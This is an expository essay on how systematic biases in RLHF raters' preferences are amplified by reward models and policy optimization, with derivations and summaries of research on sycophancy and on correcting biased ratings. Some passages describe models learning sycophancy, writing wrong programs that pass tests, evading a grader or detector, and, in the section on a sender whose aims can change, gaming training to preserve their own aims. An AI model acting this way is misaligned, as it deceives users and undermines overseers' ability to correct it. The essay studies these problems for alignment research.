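Ferrara and colleagues also prove that votes alone can't reveal a bias that all raters share equally. If everyone overrates long answers by the same amount, the votes are the same as they would be if long answers really were better by that amount.

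### Raters who work under the same conditions

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* models one way a shared error might arise. It hypothesizes that people who rate answers under sustained strain, perhaps after hours of reading distressing material, come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. If a fraction f of ratings is made in this state, and the state raises the chance of preferring the comforting answer by δ, the overall share of votes for that answer rises by f × δ.

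Suppose strain affects 20% of ratings and, in those ratings, raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer by 15 percentage points. A comparison that would have split evenly then splits 53% to 47% in favour of the comforting answer, and a reward model that fits this split exactly scores that answer 0.12 points higher. Collecting more ratings does not remove this shift, even if raters judge independently.

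Shared conditions can also cause a different problem. Raters who work for the same company, on the same schedule and with the same material may have errors that rise and fall together. This correlation leaves the average shift unchanged, but it reduces the amount of information in the ratings. For N raters in groups of n, with a correlation of ρ within each group, the number of independent raters who would be equally informative is

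N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, a thousand raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The sampling error on an even split is then about 7 percentage points instead of 1.6, so a developer looking for the 3-point shift on a single comparison would probably miss it.

Nobody has tested this mechanism. The numbers are illustrative, and the paper states that researchers haven't measured the correlation between RLHF raters. Most of the evidence that annotation work causes strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, where people look at violent or abusive material all day. The paper's model is still useful for working out how small a shift would matter, whatever its cause.

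### What reward models pick up from ratings

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of raters' habits in reward models. They examined 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train several widely used open models. When only one of the two answers had a list-like structure, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time; when only one contained jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

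The researchers then wrote pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. The models they tested disagreed with the majority of three human judges on 39% of these pairs. On average, the judges slightly disliked these features (a correlation of −0.12 between a feature's presence and their choices), but a strong reward model had come to favour them (+0.36).

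The judges weren't the people who had labelled the training data, so differing tastes may explain part of the gap. Even so, a reward model can evidently exaggerate a weak bias in the ratings or pick up a pattern that the raters wouldn't endorse. AI judges preferred the flattering version 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

Better reward models might fix some of this. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained preference models of up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of StackExchange answers ranked by votes. As they added data, the models got steadily better at spotting answers that were well written but wrong or off the point. Larger-scale training also made their scores depend less on style.

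This helps with errors that the reward model adds. It may not help when raters prefer the worse answer, because a better reward model should predict that preference more accurately. Wang and colleagues also found that neutrality about style lowered their models' scores on some tests based on subjective preferences, because the judges behind those tests cared about style. A developer who chose a reward model by its agreement with such judges could choose a more biased one.

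Wrong labels don't always do lasting damage. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested reinforcement learning with checkable answers after replacing some of the correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. It reports that performance in most settings stayed close to normal with up to 30% of the labels corrupted. Alibaba's Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science at 70%, while Llama models got worse at 50%. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion and points out that real annotation errors are often systematic.

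Neither experiment closely matches biased preferences. A wrong answer to one sum teaches a model little about the next. Raters' preference for long or agreeable answers is probably easier for a model to learn, because the same feature earns a reward on every question.

### A small gap and a large change

Once the reward model is fixed, the last stage of RLHF has an exact mathematical solution. Training maximizes the average reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the starting model. Of all the ways to spread probability over the possible answers, the best is

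trained probability = starting probability × exp(reward/λ) / Z

Z is the sum of starting probability × exp(reward/λ) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the solution, let π* stand for the distribution given by the formula. A little algebra turns the training objective into

λ log Z − λ × KL(trained model ‖ π*)

Training can't change the first term. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when the trained model matches π*. Real training algorithms only approximate this optimum.

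Suppose a model has two possible answers to a question, a correct one that it gives 80% of the time and an agreeable wrong one that it gives 20% of the time. If 55% of raters prefer the wrong answer, the reward model puts it log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20 points, ahead. Training then multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by exp(0.20/λ):

| penalty strength (λ) | odds of the wrong answer multiplied by | share of wrong answers |
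|---|---|---|
| before training | | 20% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 93% |

If only 45% of raters preferred the wrong answer, the gap would reverse, and training at λ = 0.1 would cut the share of wrong answers from 20% to about 3%. A ten-point drop in the share of raters who prefer the wrong answer would therefore change the trained model from usually wrong to almost always right.

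The damage might not show up in the ratings. At λ = 0.05, the model's accuracy has fallen from 80% to 7%. But if the same raters compared its answers with the starting model's, they would prefer the trained model's answer about 54% of the time, counting identical answers as a tie. A developer who relied on this comparison would conclude that training had worked.

In the example of strained raters, the gap of 0.12 similarly multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by 3.3 at λ = 0.1 and by 11 at λ = 0.05.

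### Answers within the model's reach

Because the formula multiplies the starting probability, an answer the starting model would never give keeps a probability of zero however high its reward. If the agreeable wrong answer starts at 1% instead of 20%, its share rises to 7% at λ = 0.1 and 36% at λ = 0.05. If it starts at one in a million, it reaches only about 55 in a million even at λ = 0.05. The practical limit may be tighter, since reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers the model writes during training, and it may never write the rarest ones.

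For training to turn a rating bias into behaviour, the model must already be able to produce an answer that triggers the bias. A model can easily produce agreement, length, lists and a confident tone, since all of these appear in ordinary text. It is much less likely to produce the elaborate schemes of persuasion theory, such as a set of reports with carefully arranged disagreements. But training proceeds in small steps, and each step can lead the model to answers the starting model would hardly ever have written. Wen and colleagues' programming model, for example, learned to write wrong programs that passed the kinds of tests people try.

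### What decides the direction

With two answers, it is easy to see which one training will favour. A real model can give countless answers, and the scores of those that agree with the user overlap with the scores of those that don't. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when agreement will increase. They consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief, and let A equal 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. From the policy formula they derive

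change in the share of agreeing answers = Cov(A, exp(reward/λ)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the starting model's answers and is positive if agreeing answers have a higher average exp(reward/λ) than other answers. If the correct answer in the example scores 0 and the wrong one 0.20, then at λ = 0.1 the covariance is 1.03 and Z is 2.29. The share of agreeing answers therefore rises by 45 percentage points, from 20% to 65%.

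When optimization is weak, only the difference in average reward matters, so agreement increases if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Stronger optimization gives more weight to exceptionally high scores, which can reverse the direction. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user and all of these score 1. Of the answers that correct the user, 90% score 0 and 10% score 3, for an average of 0.3. Under weaker optimization, at λ = 2, the share of agreeing answers rises from 50% to 55%. Under stronger optimization, at λ = 0.5, the high-scoring corrections make up most answers and the agreeing share falls to 15%. In other cases, a few exceptionally high-scoring flattering answers could turn a decrease in agreement into an increase.

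Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for best-of-N selection, in which the model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Only the ranking matters here, so a wrong answer that leads by 0.20 points does as much harm as one that leads by 2. In the two-answer example, the reward model picks the wrong answer whenever at least one of the N answers is wrong, which happens 59% of the time with four answers and 97% of the time with 16.

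If the Bradley–Terry formula describes raters' choices correctly, the mean reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds with which raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. This average can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 2% of the time. Raters then prefer agreement in 54% of comparisons, but agreeing answers have a slightly lower average reward because the fawning one scores so badly.

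If the formula doesn't describe raters well, the reward model may get the direction of their preference wrong. Shapira and colleagues show that a strong enough bias still leads to a positive reward gap, and how strong it must be depends on how badly the formula fits.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater might favour agreement out of sympathy with the user or because the rater shares the user's misconception. If the second reason is important, the bias should be strongest when the person who writes the prompt also rates the answer. That would apply to clicks from ChatGPT users, which OpenAI thought had contributed to the GPT-4o episode. Shapira and colleagues call this a conjecture and haven't tested it.

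### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. They had language models write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt, then scored the answers with three public reward models trained on human comparisons. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

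They next applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different model. As N grew, sycophancy became more common on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement and less common on the others. The average reward gap measured on one model's answers therefore predicted whether optimization would make another model's answers more or less sycophantic. The model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before it.

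These reward models favoured correction on most prompts, so the experiments don't show that optimization always encourages sycophancy. The instructions used to produce the two kinds of answer may also have affected their style. Shapira and colleagues didn't control for length or emotional tone, so a reward model might prefer an encouraging answer for reasons unrelated to agreement. Most importantly, they measured bias in reward models but not in the human ratings behind them. The link from raters to reward models rests on their theorem and on earlier evidence, such as Sharma and colleagues' finding that raters favour answers that match the user's beliefs.

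Their proposed fix is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from increasing is

λ × log(average of exp(reward/λ) for agreeing answers / average for correcting answers)

or zero if this is negative. In the two-answer example it is 0.20, exactly the advantage that the raters' bias had given the wrong answer. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models no more sycophantic than the starting one, this penalty produces the one closest to the result of ordinary RLHF.

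The penalty only prevents the problem from getting worse, so in the example the model would still give the wrong answer 20% of the time. It also requires developers to know which beliefs are false and to detect agreement reliably, which can be hard when an answer endorses a belief through selective framing. A model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues didn't test their penalty, but they cite an experiment by Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman in which a similar one reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

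### When a biased reward still improves a model

Raters also reward true quality, so optimization can improve a model even if the reward contains errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) treats the reward as the sum of true quality and an error. If the error is independent of quality and very large errors are rare enough, RLHF with a KL penalty still raises true quality. If very large errors are more common, training can produce a very high reward with almost no improvement in quality.

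The role of independence is easiest to see when quality and error both follow normal distributions. The policy formula then changes average quality by

(variance of quality + covariance of quality and error) / λ

If raters' errors are unrelated to quality, their covariance with quality is zero and training raises quality. Quality falls only if the errors favour bad answers so strongly that the negative covariance outweighs the variance in quality. A preference for bullet points may be nearly independent of quality, but a preference for agreement is not independent when the user is mistaken, because every answer that endorses the mistake is wrong.

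Two biases of similar strength in the ratings can have very different effects on behaviour. Ferrara and colleagues trained models on about 31,000 judgments from 227 real annotators, who chose much longer answers about 73% of the time and answers with Markdown formatting about as often. After DPO, a small model's answers were a third longer, at 384 tokens instead of 289. The share with formatting rose from 58% to 62%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

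The model had still learned the preference for formatting. The reward implied by its probabilities predicted the annotators' choices better when one answer had formatting and the other didn't. Under a strong length penalty, answers shrank to 138 tokens, but the share with formatting rose to 70%. A bias with little visible effect may become important once training blocks an easier way to raise the reward.

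### Where the comparison with persuasion breaks down

*The Compliance Gap* (2026) describes RLHF as the process that shapes a model's words into an optimal persuasive signal. The policy formula supports the weaker claim that training moves a model from what it already writes toward answers that score well, with λ limiting how far it moves. Whether the result is the signal a calculating sender would choose depends on several assumptions that fit training imperfectly.

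**Commitment.** A trained model's behaviour, like the prosecutor's, is already set when a rater reads its answers. But Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues point out in *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) that an AI adviser speaks after seeing the relevant facts and cannot prove what rule it follows. They think a better description is cheap talk, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model of costless messages that nobody can verify.

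Eight language models were tested on a game in which the model saw a number between 0 and 1 and sent a message to a receiver who wanted to guess it. The model's instructions said that it would do best if the receiver guessed too high by a fixed amount, such as 0.12. In theory, a sender with that incentive can credibly reveal only which of two ranges the number is in. The models instead usually stated the number plus 0.12. A receiver who knows about the incentive can subtract 0.12 to get the true number, so the exaggeration gains the sender nothing. But a receiver who believes the message will guess too high by exactly the amount the sender wants.

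Telling the models to maximize their payoff made almost no difference. When the researchers told them how many ranges the theory called for, the reasoning models named a correct range in 20–99% of their messages, so they could play strategically but mostly didn't unless prompted. Because these incentives existed only in the instructions, the experiment doesn't show how a model would behave after training that rewarded it for high guesses.

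*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) applies persuasion theory to a misaligned AI and, like the original theory, assumes that the human knows the AI's signal, meaning the rule it uses to choose its messages. Real raters have to guess that rule from experience. In *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion*, Probine, Karabag and Topcu (2025) study a receiver who learns the true state after each decision and judges every message by its record so far. They find that a sender with a fixed signal does best by giving up some persuasive power to make the signal easier to learn.

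For example, suppose a model is right 30% of the time, and a rater has learned whether 20 of its convincing answers were right. She approves new convincing answers if at least half of those 20 were. If the rater already knew how often convincing answers were right, the sender would make exactly half of them right. If he does that here, there is a 41% chance that fewer than 10 of her 20 were right and she rejects the new ones, so he can expect only 35% of all answers to be approved. If he makes 60% of the convincing answers right, he can expect about 44%.

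Learning from experience therefore pushes this sender toward honesty. But this only works if raters find out which answers were right and the model's behaviour stays the same while they learn. In RLHF, raters often never find out, and training changes the model's behaviour.

Exploiting a rater's bias can take less information than persuading a rater who reasons correctly. A prosecutor's investigation can distinguish the guilty from the innocent, but a model often can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. In that case it can't make three sevenths of its wrong answers convincing and reveal the rest as wrong. It can only make all its answers more convincing. A rater who knew the model did this and applied Bayes' rule would ignore the change, but a biased rater might not. The claim of 80% confidence in the section on anchoring worked even though the model attached it to every answer,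 right or wrong.

### How fast a deliberate sender could learn a rater's bias

The calculations for biased receivers assumed that the sender knew w, the weight the rater puts on evidence. Pan and colleagues show that he could quickly learn it by watching what she approves. Their sender knows her prior and her approval threshold but not w. In each trial, he mixes wrong answers with right ones in the proportion that would only just persuade a rater with a particular w. Her w is at least that high if she approves a convincing answer, and lower if she rejects it.

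The sender loses more by including too many wrong answers than by including too few. Pan and colleagues' method therefore starts from the lowest w at which persuasion is possible and moves up one step at a time, instead of halving the range of possible values each time. When the rater rejects an answer, the sender returns to the last value that worked and continues with a much smaller step, equal to the square of the previous one.

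The conservative rater from the section on anchoring has a prior of 0.25, a threshold of 0.60 and a w of 0.7. The steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/16 and 1/256. In a hand calculation, the sender shows her 18 convincing answers, she rejects four, and he learns that w is between 0.697 and 0.701. He would need about 55 answers in total, because he reveals the rest to be wrong.

Over T rounds, the sender's total loss from not knowing w at the start grows in proportion to log T if he keeps halving the range, but only to log log T with the better method. With that method, squaring the number of rounds, say from a thousand to a million, adds only a fixed amount to the loss. Pan and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate. They also show that in this yes-or-no setting the sender can learn just as fast without knowing the rater's prior, because he only needs to find the point at which she starts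 to approve.

Ordinary RLHF instead combines ratings from many people into one reward model, so it favours answers that suit the average rater and doesn't estimate any individual's w. In Pan and colleagues' setup, the sender also knows which answers are right, and the receiver knows the mixture he is using in each round. Their result is more relevant to an assistant that remembers its users and deliberately adapts to them. Such an assistant would need only a few dozen of a user's decisions, not access to her beliefs.

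### A sender whose aims can change

Unlike the prosecutor, a model can develop habits that win approval even if it had no initial tendency to seek it, because training changes the model itself. AISI also points out that a model that detects it is being trained may choose its answers to avoid being changed.

The policy formula treats the starting model as a fixed set of probabilities to be reweighted, so it does not account for a model that gives raters the answers that would best preserve its existing aims. Such a model's behaviour during training would be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere, even if the raters judged every answer correctly.

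## Correcting biased ratings by modelling the bias

If raters' mistakes follow a pattern, a developer could try to infer from their ratings what they would have chosen without the mistakes. But the developer would have to know which part of a rating is the mistake, and ratings alone don't show this.

### Why choices can't separate values from mistakes

In an earlier example, 80% of raters preferred a tidy program that crashes to a plain one that works, which put the tidy program 1.39 points ahead. That lead combines what the raters value with any bias in their judgment:

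observed lead = true lead + bias

Perhaps the raters care more about tidiness than about crashes, so the tidy program's true lead is 1.39 points and the bias is zero. Or perhaps they would have put it 2 points behind if they had seen it crash, and not running the code added 3.39 points. Both explanations fit the ratings perfectly, as do infinitely many others, so more ratings wouldn't show which is right.

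Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function, which records what she wants, and a planner, the procedure (biases included) that turns her wants into actions. An observer sees only the actions, and any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces those actions whatever the reward is. So even an observer who knew what she would do in every situation couldn't rule out any reward function.

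Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity doesn't help here, because three very simple explanations fit any behaviour:

- The person wants nothing and acts as she does regardless.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, and she is perfectly rational.
- She wants to avoid everything she does, and she always makes the worst choice.

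Reversing both the wants and the planner in any plausible account also produces one that is about as simple and fits the behaviour just as well. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without a full proof, that the plausible account is more complicated than the three absurd ones, because it has to record how strong each bias is and when it applies. In an anchoring experiment they mention, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of the buyers would have to include that difference.

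An observer therefore needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or what counts as a reasonable way to pursue it. People make such assumptions whenever they judge that a friend has made a mistake. A developer can make the fairly modest assumption that raters asked to pick the working program want the one that works, then run some of the programs and measure the bias directly. It remains uncertain whether the same bias applies to answers that nobody can check.

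### Learning the bias from examples

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested how well such assumptions work on simulated people walking around a 14-by-14 grid, where seven squares gave or took away points. Some were short-sighted, for example, and others were overconfident about where a step would take them. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate how a person made decisions, then searched for the rewards that would make the network act as the person had. They scored each method by how many points an ideal planner could earn using the inferred rewards, as a share of the maximum.

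| what the method assumes about the person | average score |
|---|---|
| perfectly rational | 67% |
| rational apart from random errors | 80% |
| decides in the same way every time, with known rewards in 7,000 of the 8,000 examples | 90% |
| decides in the same way every time, and is close to rational | 86% |
| decides in the same way every time | 3% |

The last row shows the identification problem in practice. That method predicted people's actions well, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless.

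Learning the bias also introduces errors, because the network imitates planning imperfectly. For a perfectly rational person, an exact calculation that assumed rationality scored 98%, while the learned models scored about 87%. The exact calculation also scored at least 87% for people with systematic biases, as long as they made no random errors. But it scored only 9% for a person whose only fault was random error. Shah and colleagues conclude that developers need a compromise between learning everything from data and assuming one particular bias.

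They also call it a strong assumption that people always decide in the same way, since someone may have different biases in different tasks. A developer would be relying on that assumption if they used raters' measured errors on mathematics to correct the same raters' ratings of political essays.

### What a good model of error is worth, and what a bad one costs

An observer who accurately models a person's mistakes can sometimes learn more from her choices than from those of someone who makes no mistakes. The clearest example in *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) is a simulated driver who has to merge into traffic. A driver who plans far ahead merges between two cars, however much she likes speed. A driver who looks only a few steps ahead does the same if she cares little about speed, but swerves off the road to overtake if she cares a lot. An observer who knows she is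 short-sighted can therefore infer from the swerve that she cares a lot about speed. The simulation allowed four possible sets of preferences. The most short-sighted driver's behaviour gave as much information as ruling out two of them, while the far-sighted driver's gave almost none.

Random error in ratings can be informative in the same way. A perfectly reliable rater picks the better answer every time, however much better it is. A rater with β = 1 picks it 52% of the time when it is better by 0.1 points and 95% of the time when it is better by 3, so how often she picks it also indicates how much better it is.

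The benefit depends on having the right model. When Chan and colleagues treated systematically biased people as rational apart from random errors, as the Bradley–Terry formula does, the inferred rewards could be worse than the observer's initial guess. For instance, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she can't see the large one further off, and the observer concludes that she doesn't care much about the large one. An approximate model of the bias often avoided this problem. Assuming the right kind of bias at the wrong strength, or the wrong form of short-sightedness, usually beat assuming random error. All these results come from simulations, in which the researchers knew the true rewards.

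In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that when people choose from a continuous range of actions, even an arbitrarily small error in the model of the rater can make the inferred reward badly wrong. But their proof relies on the person departing from the model at exactly the actions that happen to be in the data, which they think is unlikely in practice.

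The encouraging result requires that people respond to rewards in a regular way. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never lead her to prefer vanilla. In that case,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × KL(actual behaviour ‖ assumed behaviour)

Here c measures how quickly the fit worsens as the reward moves away from the best-fitting one. Suppose two answers are equally good, but a small bias leads 55% of raters to prefer the one that agrees with the user. A model without the bias predicts 50%, and the KL divergence is 0.005. If no reward gap is larger than 2 points, c is about 0.1, so the formula limits the error to about 0.3 points. The actual error is 0.20.

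Even a small error in the reward can do harm. In an earlier example, an error of 0.20 points was enough to raise the share of agreeable wrong answers from 20% to 65% at λ = 0.1. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their result limits the error in the reward but not the harm it causes, because some environments magnify small errors. Strong optimization also magnifies them.

### Modelling what raters believe

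A rater may have sensible values and still reward the wrong behaviour because she is mistaken about what the model did. In an early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but they thought it had grasped the ball and gave it a good rating. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting such a rating as a judgment of what the rater believed had happened. If we know she thought the hand had grasped the ball, we can infer from her good rating that she values grasping.

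In this model, the true value of an answer is the sum of the amounts of its features, each weighted by how much the rater values that feature. Her rating uses the same weights but applies them to the amounts she believes are there. A developer who knows her beliefs can therefore work out the weights from her ratings and apply them to the real amounts.

Suppose a rater can't run code and assumes that tidy programs work and untidy ones don't. She scores every tidy program 5 and every untidy one 0, which shows only that working and being tidy are together worth 5 points to her. The developer then shows her an untidy program with proof that it passes every test, and she gives it 4. So working is worth 4 points to her and tidiness is worth 1. A tidy program that crashes is therefore worth 1 point to her and an untidy one that works is worth 4, although she scored them 5 and 0.

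Lang and Forré prove that this works whenever every combination of features that can really occur can be made by adding or subtracting multiples of combinations that the rater sometimes believes she is seeing. In the example, one program that she judged accurately was enough to correct her ratings of all the others.

Knowing the evaluator's values can fill gaps in this evidence. In another of their examples, a robot hand has to press a button on a small grid, but the evaluator can't see one of the grid's dimensions. A reward function that added a point for pressing in one position and subtracted one for pressing in its mirror image would leave her feedback unchanged, so the feedback can't rule it out. The ambiguity disappears if we assume that she doesn't care whether the scene is mirrored, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann had in mind.

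The method's weak point is that the developer has to know what the rater believes. If she actually thought that only 80% of tidy programs work, her score of 5 would imply that tidiness is worth 1.8 points instead of 1. Lang and Forré don't expect anyone to write down a rater's beliefs exactly. They suggest that the internal activity of a very capable language model could stand in for the true features, and that of an adapted version for the features a rater would perceive. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this.

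### Giving suspect comparisons less weight

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tried a simpler correction on real language models. An AI judge reads each comparison and estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The comparison then gets its own rationality parameter:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − D)))

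The threshold t is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply β falls. In the main experiment, t was 0.40 and k was 30, so a comparison with D = 0.3 had a β of 0.95 and one with D = 0.5 had a β of 0.05. The reward model learns very little from a comparison with a β near zero.

The judge assesses the chosen answer as well as the question. One example is a puzzle about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people say she is more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A rater with some training in statistics may answer correctly. If the developer gave less weight to every rating of this question, that rater's correct answer would lose as much influence as the wrong ones.

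The researchers built their comparisons from two collections of multiple-choice questions designed to trigger biases. Each comparison paired a sound answer with a biased one. The researchers simulated the human ratings by giving each question one label that favoured the sound answer and, in the main experiment, three that favoured the biased one. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used reinforcement learning to train Mistral 7B, a small open model.

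On the larger collection, with 2,900 test questions covering 29 biases, the untrained model chose the sound answer 42.4% of the time. Training produced these results:

| sound labels : biased labels | accuracy with β fixed at 1 | accuracy with β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 : 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 : 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

A second model, Qwen3 8B, improved from 45.8% before training to 60.0% after training using the judge. The correction did not significantly change Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

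### How much more a sound label must weigh

To see what the correction requires, let d be the reward of the sound answer minus the reward of the biased one. Let β_s be the weight of the one sound label and β_b the weight of each of the three biased ones. Training picks the d that minimizes

−log σ(β_s d) − 3 log σ(−β_b d)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). At d = 0, the slope of this loss is (3β_b − β_s)/2. The loss has a single minimum, which lies at a positive d only if the slope at zero is negative. The reward model therefore prefers the sound answer only if

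β_s > 3β_b

With equal weights, the sound answer is 1.10 points behind, but with weights of 0.95 and 0.05 it is about 2.6 points ahead. If biased labels outnumbered sound ones five to one, a sound label would have to weigh more than five times as much as a biased one for the sound answer to come out ahead.

Horter and colleagues also tried fixing β at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and drawing a random β for each question. All of these gave an accuracy of about 2% on the larger collection, because if every label on a question has the same β, changing it stretches or shrinks the gap between the two answers but can't reverse their order. The correction failed for the same reason when the judge scored only how likely a question was to trigger a bias.

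If all the labels favour the biased answer, the first term of the loss disappears. Any positive β_b then makes the reward model score the biased answer higher, and a β_b of zero gives it no information about the question. The method can therefore help only if some raters got the answer right, on this question or on similar ones.

### What the judge contributed

In the main experiment, every question had the same four labels, and most of them were wrong. The model couldn't have learned from these labels which answer was sound, so it must have learned this from the judge. On a separate set of questions, the judge picked out the biased answer in 82% of pairs. Horter and colleagues compared their method only with other settings of β, so their experiment doesn't show whether human ratings corrected by a judge are better than the judge's ratings alone. A developer with such a judge might get better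 results by letting it choose the answers directly.

The judge for the larger collection was a small Mistral model, and for some biases its scores tended to point the wrong way. The researchers used 20 examples of each bias with known answers to identify those biases and reverse the scores. They also used known answers to choose k and t. To correct the judge this way on ordinary preference data, a developer would need checked examples of each bias and would have to know which bias to suspect in each comparison.

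A stronger judge, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, was right 98% of the time on the smaller collection and needed no such calibration there. Accuracy was 49% with the judge's β and about 10% without it. The corrected model beat the untrained one by 8 percentage points, but this could be due to chance because the collection had only 205 questions, 21 of them in the test set.

The gains depended heavily on whether the judge could recognise a bias. On the larger collection, the judge was right more than 85% of the time for 21 biases, and the correction raised accuracy on each of them by over 80 points compared with a fixed β. For the four biases on which the judge was right less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. A threshold like the three-to-one condition would produce this all-or-nothing pattern.

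Test questions about well-known biases are probably easier to judge than ordinary conversations. Judging whether a rater chose an answer because it flattered her or because it was right requires knowing whether it was right. AI judges also have biases, such as the preference for flattery that Bharadwaj and colleagues found.

### Rewards with visible parts

Another approach is to identify what the reward model has learned to reward and remove anything it shouldn't be rewarding. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) use a rubric, a list of behaviours that an AI grader scores separately, and take a weighted sum of the scores as the reward. They derived 329 items from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models and used 89 of them in their experiments. To set the initial weights, they had the model they were about to train rank sample answers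 according to the constitution, then fitted the weights to its rankings.

For one of the researchers' three models, Google's Gemma 3 12B, the weight on sycophancy was positive, although the constitution discourages sycophancy. An ordinary reward model could have learned the same preference without anyone noticing, but the researchers could see the weight in the list and change it.

Sycophancy is hard to score from a single answer, since praise may be deserved. So the grader removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a fresh answer, and checks whether the model's judgment has changed. To test the effect of a penalty, the researchers asked models to rate the same piece of work twice, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. A larger penalty substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models. The researchers trained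 the models on poems and mathematical solutions, but the improvement carried over to written arguments. Some difference remained even under a heavy penalty, partly because the grader made mistakes.

A rubric can also keep out a bias if its items can't represent it. In a second experiment, models recommended one of two jobs to a person with a typically female or male name. One job was held almost entirely by women and the other almost entirely by men. The researchers altered some preference labels to favour the stereotypical job. Ordinary reward models largely passed this bias on to the trained model, while the rubric-based ones passed on much less. The rubric's discrimination item records whether a model treats men and women differently but not who gets which job, so the reward model couldn't learn the stereotype through that item.

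Like the penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose, this method works only if someone has thought of the bad behaviour beforehand and a grader can detect it. Gaebler and colleagues warn that training may exploit behaviours missing from the list. They trained the model to imitate the highest-scoring answer from a fixed set. This is a milder test than reinforcement learning, where a model can search for answers that fool the grader, so we don't know how well the rubric would work there. Since the labels came from AI models or were altered on purpose, the results also don't show how well a rubric corrects biases in human ratings.

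### Who decides that a preference is a mistake?

All these methods overrule raters. When a rater says she prefers one answer, the developer trains the model as though she had preferred the other or said nothing. Horter and colleagues concede that letting a language model decide what is true "despite explicit feedback" risks paternalism. They reply that they reinterpret ratings only where long-running psychological research has shown that people choose less rationally. They also point out that people who later use the model may accept its biased answers with little questioning.

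Their reply works well for the Linda puzzle, because the rules of probability determine the right answer and most raters would presumably accept the correction once they understood it. It works less well for other items on their list, such as the sunk cost fallacy, continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it. Someone who finishes a failing project may be reasoning badly, or may think it matters to finish what one starts.

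People also disagree about what is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians systematically differed in how they explained the same behaviour. They also cite a 1974 experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky on the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles. Participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A judge that labels answers as biased has to take a side in such disputes, and which side will depend on who trained it.

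The objection is weakest when the rater is wrong about a fact that matters to her. If she chose the tidy program because she thought it worked, correcting her rating gives her what she wanted. The objection is strongest when her reaction is part of what makes an answer good. Suppose a rater prefers a comforting reply to a blunt one after a bereavement. A judge might attribute this to emotional bias, but comfort may be what she values, and testing the reply's accuracy would not show that she was wrong.

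Whether a correction is justified also depends on whose preference it overrules. A paid rater usually judges on behalf of other people, so correcting her is more like checking an employee's work than interfering in her life. A user who rates advice about her own marriage has a stronger claim to have her rating accepted as it is.

Ordinary RLHF leaves the ratings uncorrected, but it also overrules people, because it follows the majority whether or not the majority is right. When 80% of raters prefer the tidy program, the Bradley–Terry formula treats the other 20% as having made random errors, even if they were the only ones who ran the code.

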